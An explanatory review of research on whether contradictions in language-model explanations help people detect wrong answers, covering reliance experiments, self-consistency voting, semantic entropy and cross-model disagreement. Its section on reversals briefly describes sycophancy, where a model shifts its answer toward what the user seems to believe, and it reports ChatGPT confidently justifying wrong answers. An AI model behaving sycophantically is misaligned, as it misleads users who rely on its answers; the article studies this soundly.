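# Inconsistencies in language model explanations as signals that help users catch errors

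## What counts as an inconsistency, and how reliance is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually add supporting details when they answer a factual question, and people use those details to judge whether the answer is right. Sometimes the details contradict the answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a ChatGPT response that begins by saying that yes, more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The same response later gives populations of around 213 million for Brazil and around 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half.

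The researchers were testing how far people follow such responses and needed wrong answers, so they got this one by asking ChatGPT why "yes" was correct. They report that asking only the question produced similar text. A reader who does the division has a reason to reject the answer without looking anything up. It is less clear whether people do the division, how often a visible inconsistency means the answer is wrong, and how many right answers people reject once they start looking for inconsistencies.

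Kim and colleagues call the supporting details an explanation, without assuming that the details describe how the model arrived at its answer. The details may be only a justification.

### Three forms of inconsistency

An inconsistency is a set of statements that cannot all be true. At least one of them must be false, but the inconsistency alone doesn't show which.

An inconsistency between statements in a single response is an internal contradiction. The Brazil answer contains one, though it takes some arithmetic to see. An easier case came up when Kim and colleagues watched people use ChatGPT. One response included the claims that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more times than Tokyo and that both cities had hosted twice. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, counts two passages as a contradiction only if they concern the same thing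 under the same conditions, they exclude each other, and the response withdraws neither. A model that derives one result and ends on another has therefore contradicted itself only if it never withdraws the first.

Disagreement between samples is harder for an ordinary user to see. Suppose someone asks a model the Brazil question in ten new conversations and gets "no" seven times and "yes" three times. Each response may be coherent, and a person who asks once sees nothing wrong. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) tests for this kind of disagreement by repeating one question and having a second model sort the responses into groups that agree with each other. The instructions warn the second model not to invent contradictions, which matters because responses nearly always differ in some way. For example, when ChatGPT defended the correct answer on Brazil, it put the continent's population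 at about 440 million, ten million more than when it defended the wrong answer. These rounded estimates hardly contradict each other, and under either one, Brazil has less than two thirds of the continent's population.

A reversal happens within one conversation, after the user asks again or objects. A participant in the same study by Kim and colleagues had to find out whether Tesla debuted its first car before or after Dropbox was founded in 2007. ChatGPT first dated the debut to 2008 and later to 2006, which changed the answer from "after" to "before". Tesla unveiled the Roadster in 2006 and began deliveries in 2008, so the ambiguity of "debut" was probably part of the problem. The participant noticed the change and, after three more exchanges with ChatGPT, answered the question correctly.

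### Why a model can contradict itself

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software then draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the next step starts from the longer text. This random draw alone can make a model's answers to the same question disagree. If "No" has a probability of 0.7 as the first word and "Yes" has 0.3, about three in ten answers will open with "Yes".

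The same procedure makes the Brazil response unsurprising. After "Yes", which the prompt all but supplied, the likely continuation is an argument for yes. But Brazil's population appears often in the text models learn from, so the correct figure is also a likely continuation, even in an argument it undermines. No step in the procedure compares the figure with the opening word. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) describes a more mechanical slip. Asked how A relates to B, the model works out how B relates to A, then swaps the names in its final answer without reversing the relation. Models that reason at length before answering have more room to correct such slips, but they don't always do so. *Beyond Correctness*, which covers these models, includes a final answer that conflicts with the model's own derivation among the contradictions it lists.

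Training doesn't close the gap either. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that the standard methods score each response on its own. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, maximizes the sum of log p(y | x) over pairs of a prompt x and a response y, and no term in that sum compares two responses. Reinforcement learning also scores each response separately, with a reward in place of the log probability. Pres and colleagues propose adding a function that takes two prompts and their responses and returns 0 if the responses are consistent and −1 if they are not. Without something like it, agreement across responses is a by-product of the model being right, or at least wrong in the same way each time. A reward for a whole response could penalize contradictions within it, but only if the grading catches them.

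Reversals are also caused by sycophancy, a model's tendency to shift its answer toward what the user seems to believe. Models can learn this when developers tune them on human ratings. Pres and colleagues treat sycophancy as an inconsistency in its own right because each reply can look fine alone, and the fault appears only when someone compares replies given to users with different opinions.

### Why fluent explanations persuade

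An explanation without a contradiction can still help users if bad arguments look worse to them than good ones, but mostly they don't look much worse. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), high school graduates saw answers, half of them wrong, to problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam. People who saw the answer alone accepted 60% of the right answers and 54% of the wrong ones. With an explanation arguing for the answer, they accepted 74% and 58%. With 25 people per condition and eight answers each, the four-point rise on wrong answers could easily be noise. The abstract also says that reasoning traces, the long working-out that some models produce before answering, raise acceptance of both right and wrong answers. But with traces, acceptance of right answers rose to 75% while acceptance of wrong ones stayed at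 54%.

A larger study supports the same conclusion about fluency. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was correct. Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this ability as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. People reading the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' own internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78. The internal probabilities therefore contained usable information about likely errors, and readers got little of it from the explanations.

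One reason Kim and colleagues suggest is that readers who are short of time or knowledge rely on surface cues such as fluency, and a model's prose is fluent whether or not the answer is right. Another is that people tend to prefer longer and more detailed explanations, and training on their ratings builds that preference into the models. Many of their interviewees also thought step-by-step text showed how the system had reached its answer.

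Readers rely less on an answer when its reasoning looks bad to them. In a study by Palod and colleagues, participants accepted 87% of answers when they rated the reasoning trace helpful and 36% when they rated it unhelpful. An unhelpful rating was only a weak sign of error, however, since the published rates imply that about 56% of the answers behind unhelpful traces were wrong, compared with 45% behind helpful ones.

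The effect of an explanation also depends on what other information the reader has. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), 208 people decided whether to use an AI system's fact-checking verdicts and could open the underlying documents with one click. Most people opened every document. Written explanations had no detectable effect on how often they followed the system, whether it was right or wrong.

### Trust and behavior

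How much people say they trust a model is a poor guide to how much they rely on it, so asking them is not enough. In *Show me the evidence*, stated trust correlated with following the system's advice at r = 0.425, which accounts for about 18% of the variation between people. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) describes students who relied heavily on AI even though they complained about its hallucinations and weak mathematics.

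People can put more trust in an explanation that is less helpful for catching errors. In an experiment reported in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), people judged the fat content of meals with the help of a simulated AI. They preferred and trusted the version that listed the ingredients it had recognized, but they were better at catching the AI's errors with the version that showed similar plates of food. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and concluded that trust ratings don't show whether people rely on AI when they should.

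So the better experiments record behavior. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat overreliance as something a person does: accepting a model's answer when it is wrong. Underreliance is the opposite mistake, rejecting an answer that is right. Two rates capture both:

- The correct-acceptance rate, Ac, is the share of the model's correct answers that users accept. Underreliance is 1 − Ac.
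- The wrong-acceptance rate, Aw, is the share of the model's wrong answers that users accept. This is overreliance.

Both rates treat each answer as either accepted or rejected in full. Ibrahim and colleagues object that in real conversations with a model, people adopt one paragraph and ignore the next, or drift toward the model's framing over many turns. The objection is fair, and it is one reason most of the evidence comes from short questions with a known answer.

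Acceptance also differs from influence. Someone who already thought that Brazil held half the continent will accept a "no" without any help. Studies that collect people's answers both before and after showing them the model's can separate the two with the switch fraction, which is the share of people who changed to the model's answer among those whose first answer differed from it. This share varies widely with how sure people were initially. In separate experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), models flipped people's beliefs 89% of the time when initial confidence was low and 44% when it was high.

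*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) presents a model of advice-taking that connects the two measures. Suppose a user alone answers a yes/no question correctly with probability h, whether or not the AI is right, and never changes an answer that the AI shares. She accepts a correct answer either because she already held it or because she switched to it, so Ac = h + (1 − h) × Sc, where Sc is the switch fraction toward correct answers. Likewise, Aw = (1 − h) + h × Sw, where Sw is the switch fraction toward wrong answers. Across the paper's ten datasets, ranging from skin cancer to fake hotel reviews, people switched to correct advice 34% of the time and to wrong advice 20% of the time. For a user with h = 0.7, that gives an Ac of 80% and an Aw of 44%, though in both cases she would have given most of the accepted answers without advice.

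### Discrimination and suspicion

The two rates determine how often users end up right. Take a yes/no question and a model that is right with probability p. When the model is right, the user is right by accepting, which happens at the rate Ac. When the model is wrong, the user is right by rejecting, because only one other answer remains, and that happens at the rate 1 − Aw. Weighting the two cases by how often they occur gives:

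user accuracy = p × Ac + (1 − p) × (1 − Aw)

With more than two options, the second term is only an upper limit, because a person can reject a wrong answer and pick another wrong one.

Suppose users accept 80% of a model's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. A designer tries two warnings, and with either one, users accept only 40% of the wrong answers. The first warning makes users suspicious of everything, so they also accept fewer of the right answers (63%). The second helps them pick out the wrong answers, and they still accept 80% of the right ones.

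Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, separates these cases with the sensitivity index d′ = z(Ac) − z(Aw), where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1). The index is zero when users accept right and wrong answers equally often. Under the theory's usual assumptions, it doesn't change if users only become more or less willing to accept answers in general.

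| | Ac | Aw | d′ | User accuracy at p = 0.5 | User accuracy at p = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No warning | 80% | 60% | 0.59 | 60% | 76% |
| General suspicion | 63% | 40% | 0.59 | 61.5% | 62.7% |
| Better discrimination | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | 70% | 78% |

A study that reported only Aw would score the two warnings as equals. Accuracy can mislead as well, a point that *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes about AI-assisted decisions in general: when the model is wrong half the time, general suspicion even looks mildly useful. With a model that is right nine times in ten, the same suspicion costs 13 points. (A user who accepted everything from that model would be right 90% of the time, better than any row of the table.)

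Researchers often set up these experiments so that the model is wrong half the time. Palod and colleagues did so, reasoning that a nearly perfect model makes too few mistakes to study. This is a sensible way to measure Aw, but any result that depends on p needs converting before it applies to a better model. Their main measure, false trust, is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, or (1 − p) × Aw / [p × Ac + (1 − p) × Aw]. It was 47% for people who saw only the answers. If the same people kept the same acceptance rates with a model that was right 90% of the time, it would be 9%.

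## How well inconsistency predicts that an answer is wrong

An inconsistency is a useful warning only if it appears more often with wrong answers than with right ones. Nearly all the evidence concerns disagreement between samples, because software can ask a model the same question many times and compare the answers without anyone reading the explanations.

### From voting to warning

Comparing a model's answers to the same problem began as a way to improve accuracy. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had models work through each problem 40 times and kept the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, this vote raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. The 56.5% baseline used a single response, in which the model always chose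 the most probable next token.

Voting among sampled responses works if correct reasoning leads to the same answer and mistakes lead to different ones. In one example, PaLM answered in its single response that Albany, Georgia, is the most populous Albany in the United States. It reached the opposite conclusion in two sampled responses. One named Albany, New York, as the largest, and the other gave populations of about 88,000 for Georgia's Albany and about 95,000 for New York's. Those figures weren't exact, but the errors were too small to change the answer.

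On GSM8K, the share of samples that agreed with the winning answer in the vote tracked accuracy closely, so a narrow win was a sign that the answer might be wrong. The probabilities that the model assigned to its own responses were much less useful, because they were about the same for right and wrong solutions. Most of the gain in accuracy from voting came from the first five or ten samples.

A vote needs answers that a program can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice options. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) extended the comparison to prose by generating several more passages from the same prompt and scoring each sentence of the original by how well the other passages support it. The passages should agree on a person's birthplace if the model has learned it, and differ if the model is making it up. The survey *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024) lists the ways of scoring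 support, from counting shared word sequences to asking a language model. Asking a model worked best but took a lot of computation. The method was tested on only 238 GPT-3 passages, mostly about individual people, and a score for a whole sentence can't show which part of it is false.

### Semantic entropy

Two responses can differ in wording and still give the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by measuring how much the meanings vary. Their method has three steps:

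1. Sample ten answers to the question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. A language model makes this judgment.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c), where P(c) is the probability of group c.

The simplest version sets P(c) to the share of samples in the group. Suppose ten answers fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1. Then

SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

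A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. Ten answers with one meaning have an entropy of −1 × ln 1 = 0, and ten answers with ten meanings have an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.30. Entropy and vote share don't always rank questions the same way. A split of 5 and 5 has an entropy of only 0.69, although its leading answer has less support than the group of 6. Neither number identifies the right answer, which could be in the group of 3 or in no group.

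Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six open models and five sets of questions. They scored it by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the measure Steyvers and colleagues used for human readers, where 0.5 is chance. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy computed on exact wording and 0.70 for a prompt asking the model whether its answer was true. Readers of ordinary explanations scored about 0.6 in Steyvers's study, though on other questions and other models. The comparison suggests that ten sampled answers give software better information than one answer gives a person. Developers have since built interfaces that mark the claims on which samples differ.

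Some of the false alarms come from the grouping step. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model correctly answered 1 October 1998. Of three further samples, two gave the full date and one gave only the year. The grouping step treated the full date and the year as different meanings, though a person would probably have seen no conflict between them, so the correct answer received a high entropy.

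### Errors that repeat

Semantic entropy is designed to detect answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that sampling again could produce a different answer. Farquhar and colleagues call these confabulations and warn that the method doesn't help when a model has learned something false and repeats it.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how badly inconsistency predicts errors that a model repeats across samples. They took a model's default answer, generated 15 more samples and called a wrong answer self-consistent if all 16 meant the same thing. For each of four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, they built a pair of test sets from science questions and another pair from trivia. Both sets in a pair included right answers, but one had only self-consistent errors and the other had only errors that varied. Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and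 0.92 on errors that varied and between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

A score below 0.5 is worse than guessing. This can happen with self-consistent errors because, by definition, their entropy is at or near zero, the lowest possible value. Some right answers have higher entropy because the model's responses occasionally disagree. Ranking answers by entropy therefore makes the wrong ones look safer than the right ones.

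Taking more samples doesn't help distinguish consistent errors from equally consistent right answers. If a model gives anything other than its main answer with probability q, then k samples all give the main answer with probability (1 − q)^k. With q at 1%, that is 86% for 15 samples and 37% for 100. A hundred samples will often include a different answer, but this happens just as often when the main answer is right and q is the same. Extra samples give a more precise estimate of q, but q is no higher for these errors than for many right answers.

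Tan and colleagues also counted errors in models from 1 to 72 billion parameters. Errors that varied became much rarer as models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly, so self-consistent errors made up a growing share of the total. That share can be roughly estimated, because a detector's AUROC over all errors is the average of its AUROC on each type, weighted by how common each type is, provided both types are compared with the same correct answers. Semantic entropy averaged 0.88 on the varying errors and 0.46 on the self-consistent ones. If its overall AUROC were 0.79, as Farquhar and colleagues reported, about one error in five would be self-consistent. The two studies used different models and different amounts of randomness in sampling, so this is only an order-of-magnitude guess.

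It isn't clear why models repeat particular errors. Tan and colleagues suggest causes including common misconceptions in the training data. A lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation, though. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) first checked that a model reliably answered a question correctly when asked directly, then asked the same question in other settings that should not have affected the answer. The model gave some wrong answers with high certainty, even though it had answered the same questions correctly before.

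Rewording the question probably exposes some of these confident errors but misses many. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that the same model gave at least two different answers to 15% to 30% of benchmark questions across paraphrases. But Simhi and colleagues found that the confident errors were more stable across prompts than other errors were.

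### Asking a different model

A second model provides better new evidence if it makes different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. On the other 90%, comparing the two models might have revealed a problem.

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, turned this into a score. It uses a measure of how similar two responses are in meaning, where 1 means identical:

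- A model's own uncertainty is 1 minus the average similarity among its responses.
- Total uncertainty is 1 minus the average similarity between its responses and those of other models.
- The difference between the two is the part that only other models reveal.

If a model gives the same wrong date every time, its own uncertainty is 0. If other models' answers have an average similarity of 0.4 to that date, total uncertainty is 0.6, all of it from the comparison between models.

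The MIT-led group tested this on ten tasks with five models of similar size from different companies. To keep the number of samples equal, they compared ten samples from one model with two from each of the five. The new score beat the single-model score on every task on average, with the largest gain in AUROC (0.15) on HotpotQA, where questions require combining several facts. Even among the 5% of responses on which the models' own uncertainty was lowest, other models disagreed more with wrong answers than with right ones. Some earlier methods used a second model only when the first model's uncertainty was high, and this result suggests that they skip the cases where a second model is most needed.

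In *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* (MIT News, March 2026), Hamidieh argues that getting the same answer from ChatGPT repeatedly doesn't make it correct, but a different answer from Claude or Gemini gives the user new information.

Adding other models improves error detection, but the scores remain modest on stronger models. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the single-model score had an AUROC of 0.59 for GPT-4o and 0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is close to guessing. The combined score reached 0.70 and 0.58. On HotpotQA, discarding the most doubtful fifth of the answers left 69.2% of the rest correct with the combined score and 66.2% with the single-model score. The three-point gain is useful, but about 31% of the remaining answers were still wrong.

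Some comparisons require less computation. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) runs the first model's answer through a second model and measures how improbable the answer is under that model, which generates no text of its own. Tan and colleagues trained a small classifier on a second model's internal activity as it processed the first model's answer. For Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on science questions, combining this with a classifier on the first model raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.88. The combination does far better than semantic entropy on such errors, but it requires labeled training examples and access to the models' internals, so it is a tool for developers.

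All of these methods assume that models make errors independently. Hamidieh and colleagues note that models with similar training data may agree on a falsehood, in which case the disagreement between them understates the risk of error. *CogGym* (2026), which compares model and human judgments in published psychology experiments, found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to do well and badly on the same experiments. The experiments test graded judgments rather than facts, so the models' factual errors could overlap more or less than this.

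When every model misses a question, the answer key may also be wrong. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports 107 medical questions that all twelve tested models missed. On the three it reproduces, the models agreed with one another but not with the key. One question depended on a figure that the dataset left out, and another had a garbled "correct" option. No clinician has reviewed these questions, but they suggest that some answers recorded as self-consistent errors are correct, or are reasonable responses to questions that can't be answered as written.

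The opposite problem arises when a question has many good answers. Two accurate summaries of one article can differ widely, so disagreement between models is weak evidence that either is wrong. Hamidieh and colleagues found their cross-model measure weakest on summarization and strongest on tasks with essentially one correct answer.

### Current models on easy questions

Most of these studies tested models that are now old or small. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on the strongest models of late 2026. It presents a Google benchmark of 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The variants differ in wording, objects or layout, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the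 Easiest Questions*.

On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. On the stricter score, a family counts as correct only if the model gets all four variants right in each of four attempts. The same five models averaged 85.8% on that score, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

If errors were independent, the stricter score would be much lower. A model that is right 97% of the time would get 16 independent answers all right only 0.97^16 = 61% of the time. The errors must therefore cluster, with none in most families and several in a few. This clustering makes inconsistency more useful as a warning, because a second attempt is more likely to be wrong on a question that is hard for the model than on an average one.

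The same numbers imply that even when a model fails the strict test on a family of easy questions, most of its answers in that family are right. Every wrong answer belongs to a family that failed the test, and about 14% of families did. If 3% of all answers were wrong, then about 21% of the answers in the failed families were wrong (0.03 divided by 0.142) and 79% were right. With error rates of 2% and 4%, the ends of the reported range, the share of right answers in those families would be 86% and 72%. The share may be lower for the one variant that causes the failure.

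A user would see only some of this unreliability as inconsistency, because two variants can have different correct answers. Answers visibly conflict only across repeated attempts at the same question. Such conflicts seem to be common among the failures. The top five models scored 100% on a looser measure that requires one success in four attempts, which suggests that their errors were intermittent. By contrast, Tan's self-consistent errors persisted across 16 answers to questions about science and trivia.

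The exam's questions don't represent what people usually ask, because a seed question was included only if at least one of five models (Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were among them) answered it wrongly at least once in four tries. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 316 questions include a picture and that 73% of the wrong answers came from misperceiving one. Disagreement between attempts is probably rarer on easy, text-only questions.

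### How often one response contradicts itself

Internal contradictions are the inconsistencies that a user can see without asking twice, but there is much less evidence on how often they occur. Voting, semantic entropy and comparisons between models all rely on differences between responses, so they would miss ChatGPT's Brazil answer if ten samples all said "yes" and all gave populations that imply "no". To count such cases, a person or a machine must check every statement in a response against every other, with a rule for handling corrections that the model makes along the way.

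Kim and colleagues collected examples from an older ChatGPT, and *Beyond Correctness* applies its test categories to newer models. This evidence doesn't show how often models contradict themselves in ordinary use, or how large any decline has been.

A model's accuracy limits how often its responses can combine a contradiction with a wrong answer. If it gets 97% of easy questions right, that can happen in no more than 3% of its responses to them. Accuracy doesn't similarly limit contradictions in responses with right answers, since a model can get a supporting detail wrong, like the populations of the two Albanys, and still reach the correct conclusion. As models improve, a larger share of the contradictions users find should therefore be in responses with right answers, unless contradictions in those responses disappear just as fast.

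### What a flag is worth

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an answer is right when a user sees an inconsistency. The calculation uses three numbers: the model's accuracy p, the share f of right answers that come with an inconsistency, and the share h of wrong answers that come with one.

P(right | inconsistency) = p × f / [p × f + (1 − p) × h]

As an illustration, if a model is right 95% of the time, and inconsistency appears with 5% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, then most of its inconsistent answers are right. Out of 1,000 answers, 950 are right, and 47.5 of those are inconsistent. The other 50 are wrong, and 20 of those are inconsistent. So 47.5 of the 67.5 inconsistent answers, or about 70%, are right. This happens even though a wrong answer is eight times as likely as a right one to be inconsistent, because the model gives 19 times as many right answers as wrong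 ones.

With the same two rates, the meaning of a flag changes completely with the accuracy of the model:

| Model accuracy | Flagged answers per 1,000 | Flagged answers that are right | Unflagged answers that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 225 | 11% | 61% |
| 80% | 120 | 33% | 86% |
| 95% | 68 | 70% | 97% |
| 99% | 54 | 93% | 99% |

Experiments in which half the answers are wrong belong in the top row, where rejecting every flagged answer is an excellent policy. Above an accuracy of 8/9, or about 89%, a flagged answer is more likely to be right than wrong, so a user who rejects it outright will usually be making a mistake. Checking it may still be sensible, but whether acting on a flag is worthwhile also depends on how much effort the check takes and how people respond to warnings.

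The illustrative rates somewhat overstate how well the detectors work. If doubt scores follow normal curves of equal width, the assumption behind d′, then catching 40% of wrong answers while flagging 5% of right ones requires an AUROC of about 0.84. At semantic entropy's average of 0.79, a detector that flags 5% of right answers would catch about 31% of wrong ones. At the 0.59 that Hamidieh and colleagues measured for GPT-4o's own disagreement, it would catch about 9%, and 91% of the flagged answers from a model with 95% accuracy would be right. These figures are approximate because real scores don't follow normal curves exactly.

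As models improve, the warning can weaken in two ways at once. Higher accuracy moves the user down the table. If the errors that vary also disappear faster than the self-consistent ones, as Tan and colleagues observed, h falls too, because a smaller share of the remaining errors come with an inconsistency. If accuracy stays at 95% and h falls from 40% to 20%, the share of flagged answers that are right rises from 70% to 83%.

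## Contradictions inside a single explanation

A contradiction within one response is the easiest of these warnings to get, because the user doesn't have to ask the question again or run a detector. It helps only if the user notices it and acts on it. Kim and colleagues examined both steps, first by watching people use ChatGPT and then in an experiment.

### Watching people use ChatGPT

In the first study, 16 people each answered three questions with ChatGPT's help while thinking aloud on a video call. One question was about general knowledge, one was about health or law, and one was a math problem. Participants could send as many messages as they liked and open any sources ChatGPT linked to, but couldn't search the web themselves.

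That makes 48 attempts, each being one person working on one question. ChatGPT's first answer was right in 34 attempts, and participants ended up agreeing with it in 33 of those. It was wrong in 13, and participants followed it in 9 of those. In the remaining attempt, ChatGPT didn't answer at first. Average confidence was 6.15 out of 7 when participants followed a wrong answer and 5.97 when they followed a right one. Nine cases are very few, but they give no sign that people felt less sure when they were being misled.

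The participants then retried the same three questions with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT why its answer might be wrong. They changed their final answer in only 3 of 47 attempts, each time from wrong to right. In two of the three, ChatGPT had given the right answer in the second round, so the participants may have just followed it again. Some people became more confident because ChatGPT kept giving the same answer, which is poor evidence that the answer is right if the model tends to repeat that error.

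Participants who did notice an inconsistency often asked more questions to resolve it, as in the Tesla case. Another participant rejected ChatGPT's answer, saying they trusted it less because it couldn't answer simple questions consistently. But participants corrected wrong answers mainly by checking sources rather than by noticing inconsistencies. Over both rounds, they reached the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong one. They had checked sources in 7 of those cases and used other strategies, such as asking repeatedly about one piece of information, in the other 4.

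A search for contradictions would miss an error in a starting assumption, as one of the corrections shows. The problem was to work out how many grains of rice go on the last square of a Go board if the first square gets one grain and each following square gets twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size. A calculation based on the wrong size can still be consistent, and the participant accepted it until a source revealed the mistake.

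People thinking aloud in front of a researcher probably read more carefully than they would alone. Participants in the think-aloud sessions opened sources in about 64% of cases, compared with 26% in the online experiment that followed.

### How explanations and sources changed acceptance

The experiment had 308 American participants, and Kim and colleagues registered their analysis plan before collecting the data. Each participant answered eight questions, each with two possible answers, with help from a fictional AI system named Theta. The researchers prepared Theta's responses in advance using ChatGPT and Perplexity AI, a search engine built on language models. They varied whether each response gave the right answer, whether it included an explanation, and whether it included links to three sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations once, so Theta was right half the time, but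 participants didn't know this and got no feedback.

To get hard questions, the researchers wrote 32 from facts in children's books, tested them on 50 people, and kept 12 that fewer than half had answered correctly. Random guessing would do better than that, so intuition tends to mislead people on these questions. Theta's wrong answers often matched what people already believed.

The table gives the acceptance rates, plus the sensitivity index d′ and the share of final answers that were right, both calculated from those rates.

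| Response included | Right answers accepted (Ac) | Wrong answers accepted (Aw) | d′ | User accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | 51.5% |

The negative d′ values mean that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This happened because of how the researchers picked the questions, so it doesn't show how users behave in general.

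Averaged over responses with and without sources, explanations raised acceptance of right answers from 70.3% to 79.1% and of wrong answers from 73.2% to 79.9%. They showed little sign of helping people tell the two apart, as d′ rose slightly for responses without sources and fell slightly for responses with them.

Sources worked better. Adding them without an explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. The links were real, relevant and mostly accurate, which users can't generally count on. Even so, 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. Participants who opened a source for a wrong answer rejected that answer 37% of the time and still accepted it the other 63%. Those who had sources but left them closed rejected the wrong answer 24% of the time. Participants chose whether to click, so some of that difference may come from who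 clicked and when.

Adding an explanation to the sources undid much of this benefit, raising participants' acceptance of wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%.

### Seven in ten accepted a contradicted answer

While preparing the responses, the researchers compared every pair of statements in each explanation. They found a contradiction in 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers and in none of the 12 for right answers. One of the three was the Brazil response. In another, the answer was that skin has a higher percentage of water than the lungs, but the explanation gave 64% for skin and 83% for the lungs. In the third, the answer was that every mammal except the platypus gives birth to live young, but the explanation listed echidnas among the mammals that lay eggs.

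Participants accepted 83.3% of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent and 69.7% when it contradicted itself (p = .002). The paper also reports accuracy of 16.7% and 30.3%, which is the same result, because with only two options, rejecting a wrong answer means choosing the right one.

A drop of almost 14 points is large, given that nobody pointed out the contradictions. But about seven in ten participants still accepted an answer that contradicted its own explanation, in conditions fairly favorable for spotting errors. The instructions had warned them that Theta's responses might be inconsistent even when they sounded convincing. The responses were also short (under 180 words), and each of the three contained the facts needed to work out the correct answer.

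Most participants don't seem to have thought that the self-contradictory explanations were bad. They rated how well the response justified its answer at 5.13 out of 7 when the explanation contradicted itself and 5.59 when it didn't. Wrong answers with no explanation averaged about 3.4, so participants still rated a self-contradictory explanation as much better than none.

Kim and colleagues also write that people relied less on wrong answers with inconsistent explanations than on wrong answers with no explanation. The evidence for this is weak. Kim's slides on the study put participants' accuracy without an explanation at 26.8%, so they accepted 73.2% of those wrong answers, only 3.5 points more than with an inconsistent explanation. There were 616 responses without an explanation and 155 with an inconsistent one. If the responses are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference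 is about 4.1 points, so a gap of 3.5 could easily be chance. The p-value of .002 is for the comparison with consistent explanations. A safer reading is that a contradiction roughly cancels the extra persuasion that an explanation adds.

### Three questions out of twelve

The comparison with consistent explanations may also reflect differences between the questions. The researchers randomly assigned which questions came with explanations, but they used the contradictions that ChatGPT happened to produce, which were all in three questions. If people find it hard to believe that two thirds of a continent live in one country, they will reject that answer more often whether or not they notice the population figures.

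The 155 responses to inconsistent explanations come from only three questions, so the comparison is effectively between three questions and nine. Suppose acceptance of wrong answers varies between questions with a standard deviation of 10 points, for reasons unrelated to contradictions. If three of the twelve questions were picked at random, the gap between the groups would have a standard deviation of 10 × √(1/3 + 1/9), or about 6.7 points. The observed gap would be about two standard deviations, which is suggestive but much weaker evidence than p = .002. If questions varied by 15 points, the gap would be only 1.4 standard deviations. The reported test compares individual responses and doesn't account for variation between questions.

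A fairly easy way to check whether the questions themselves are the cause is to look at the participants who saw the same three wrong answers without explanations. If they accepted those answers about as often as other wrong answers shown without explanations, the questions aren't the cause. The paper's averages pool all twelve questions, so this comparison can't be made from them.

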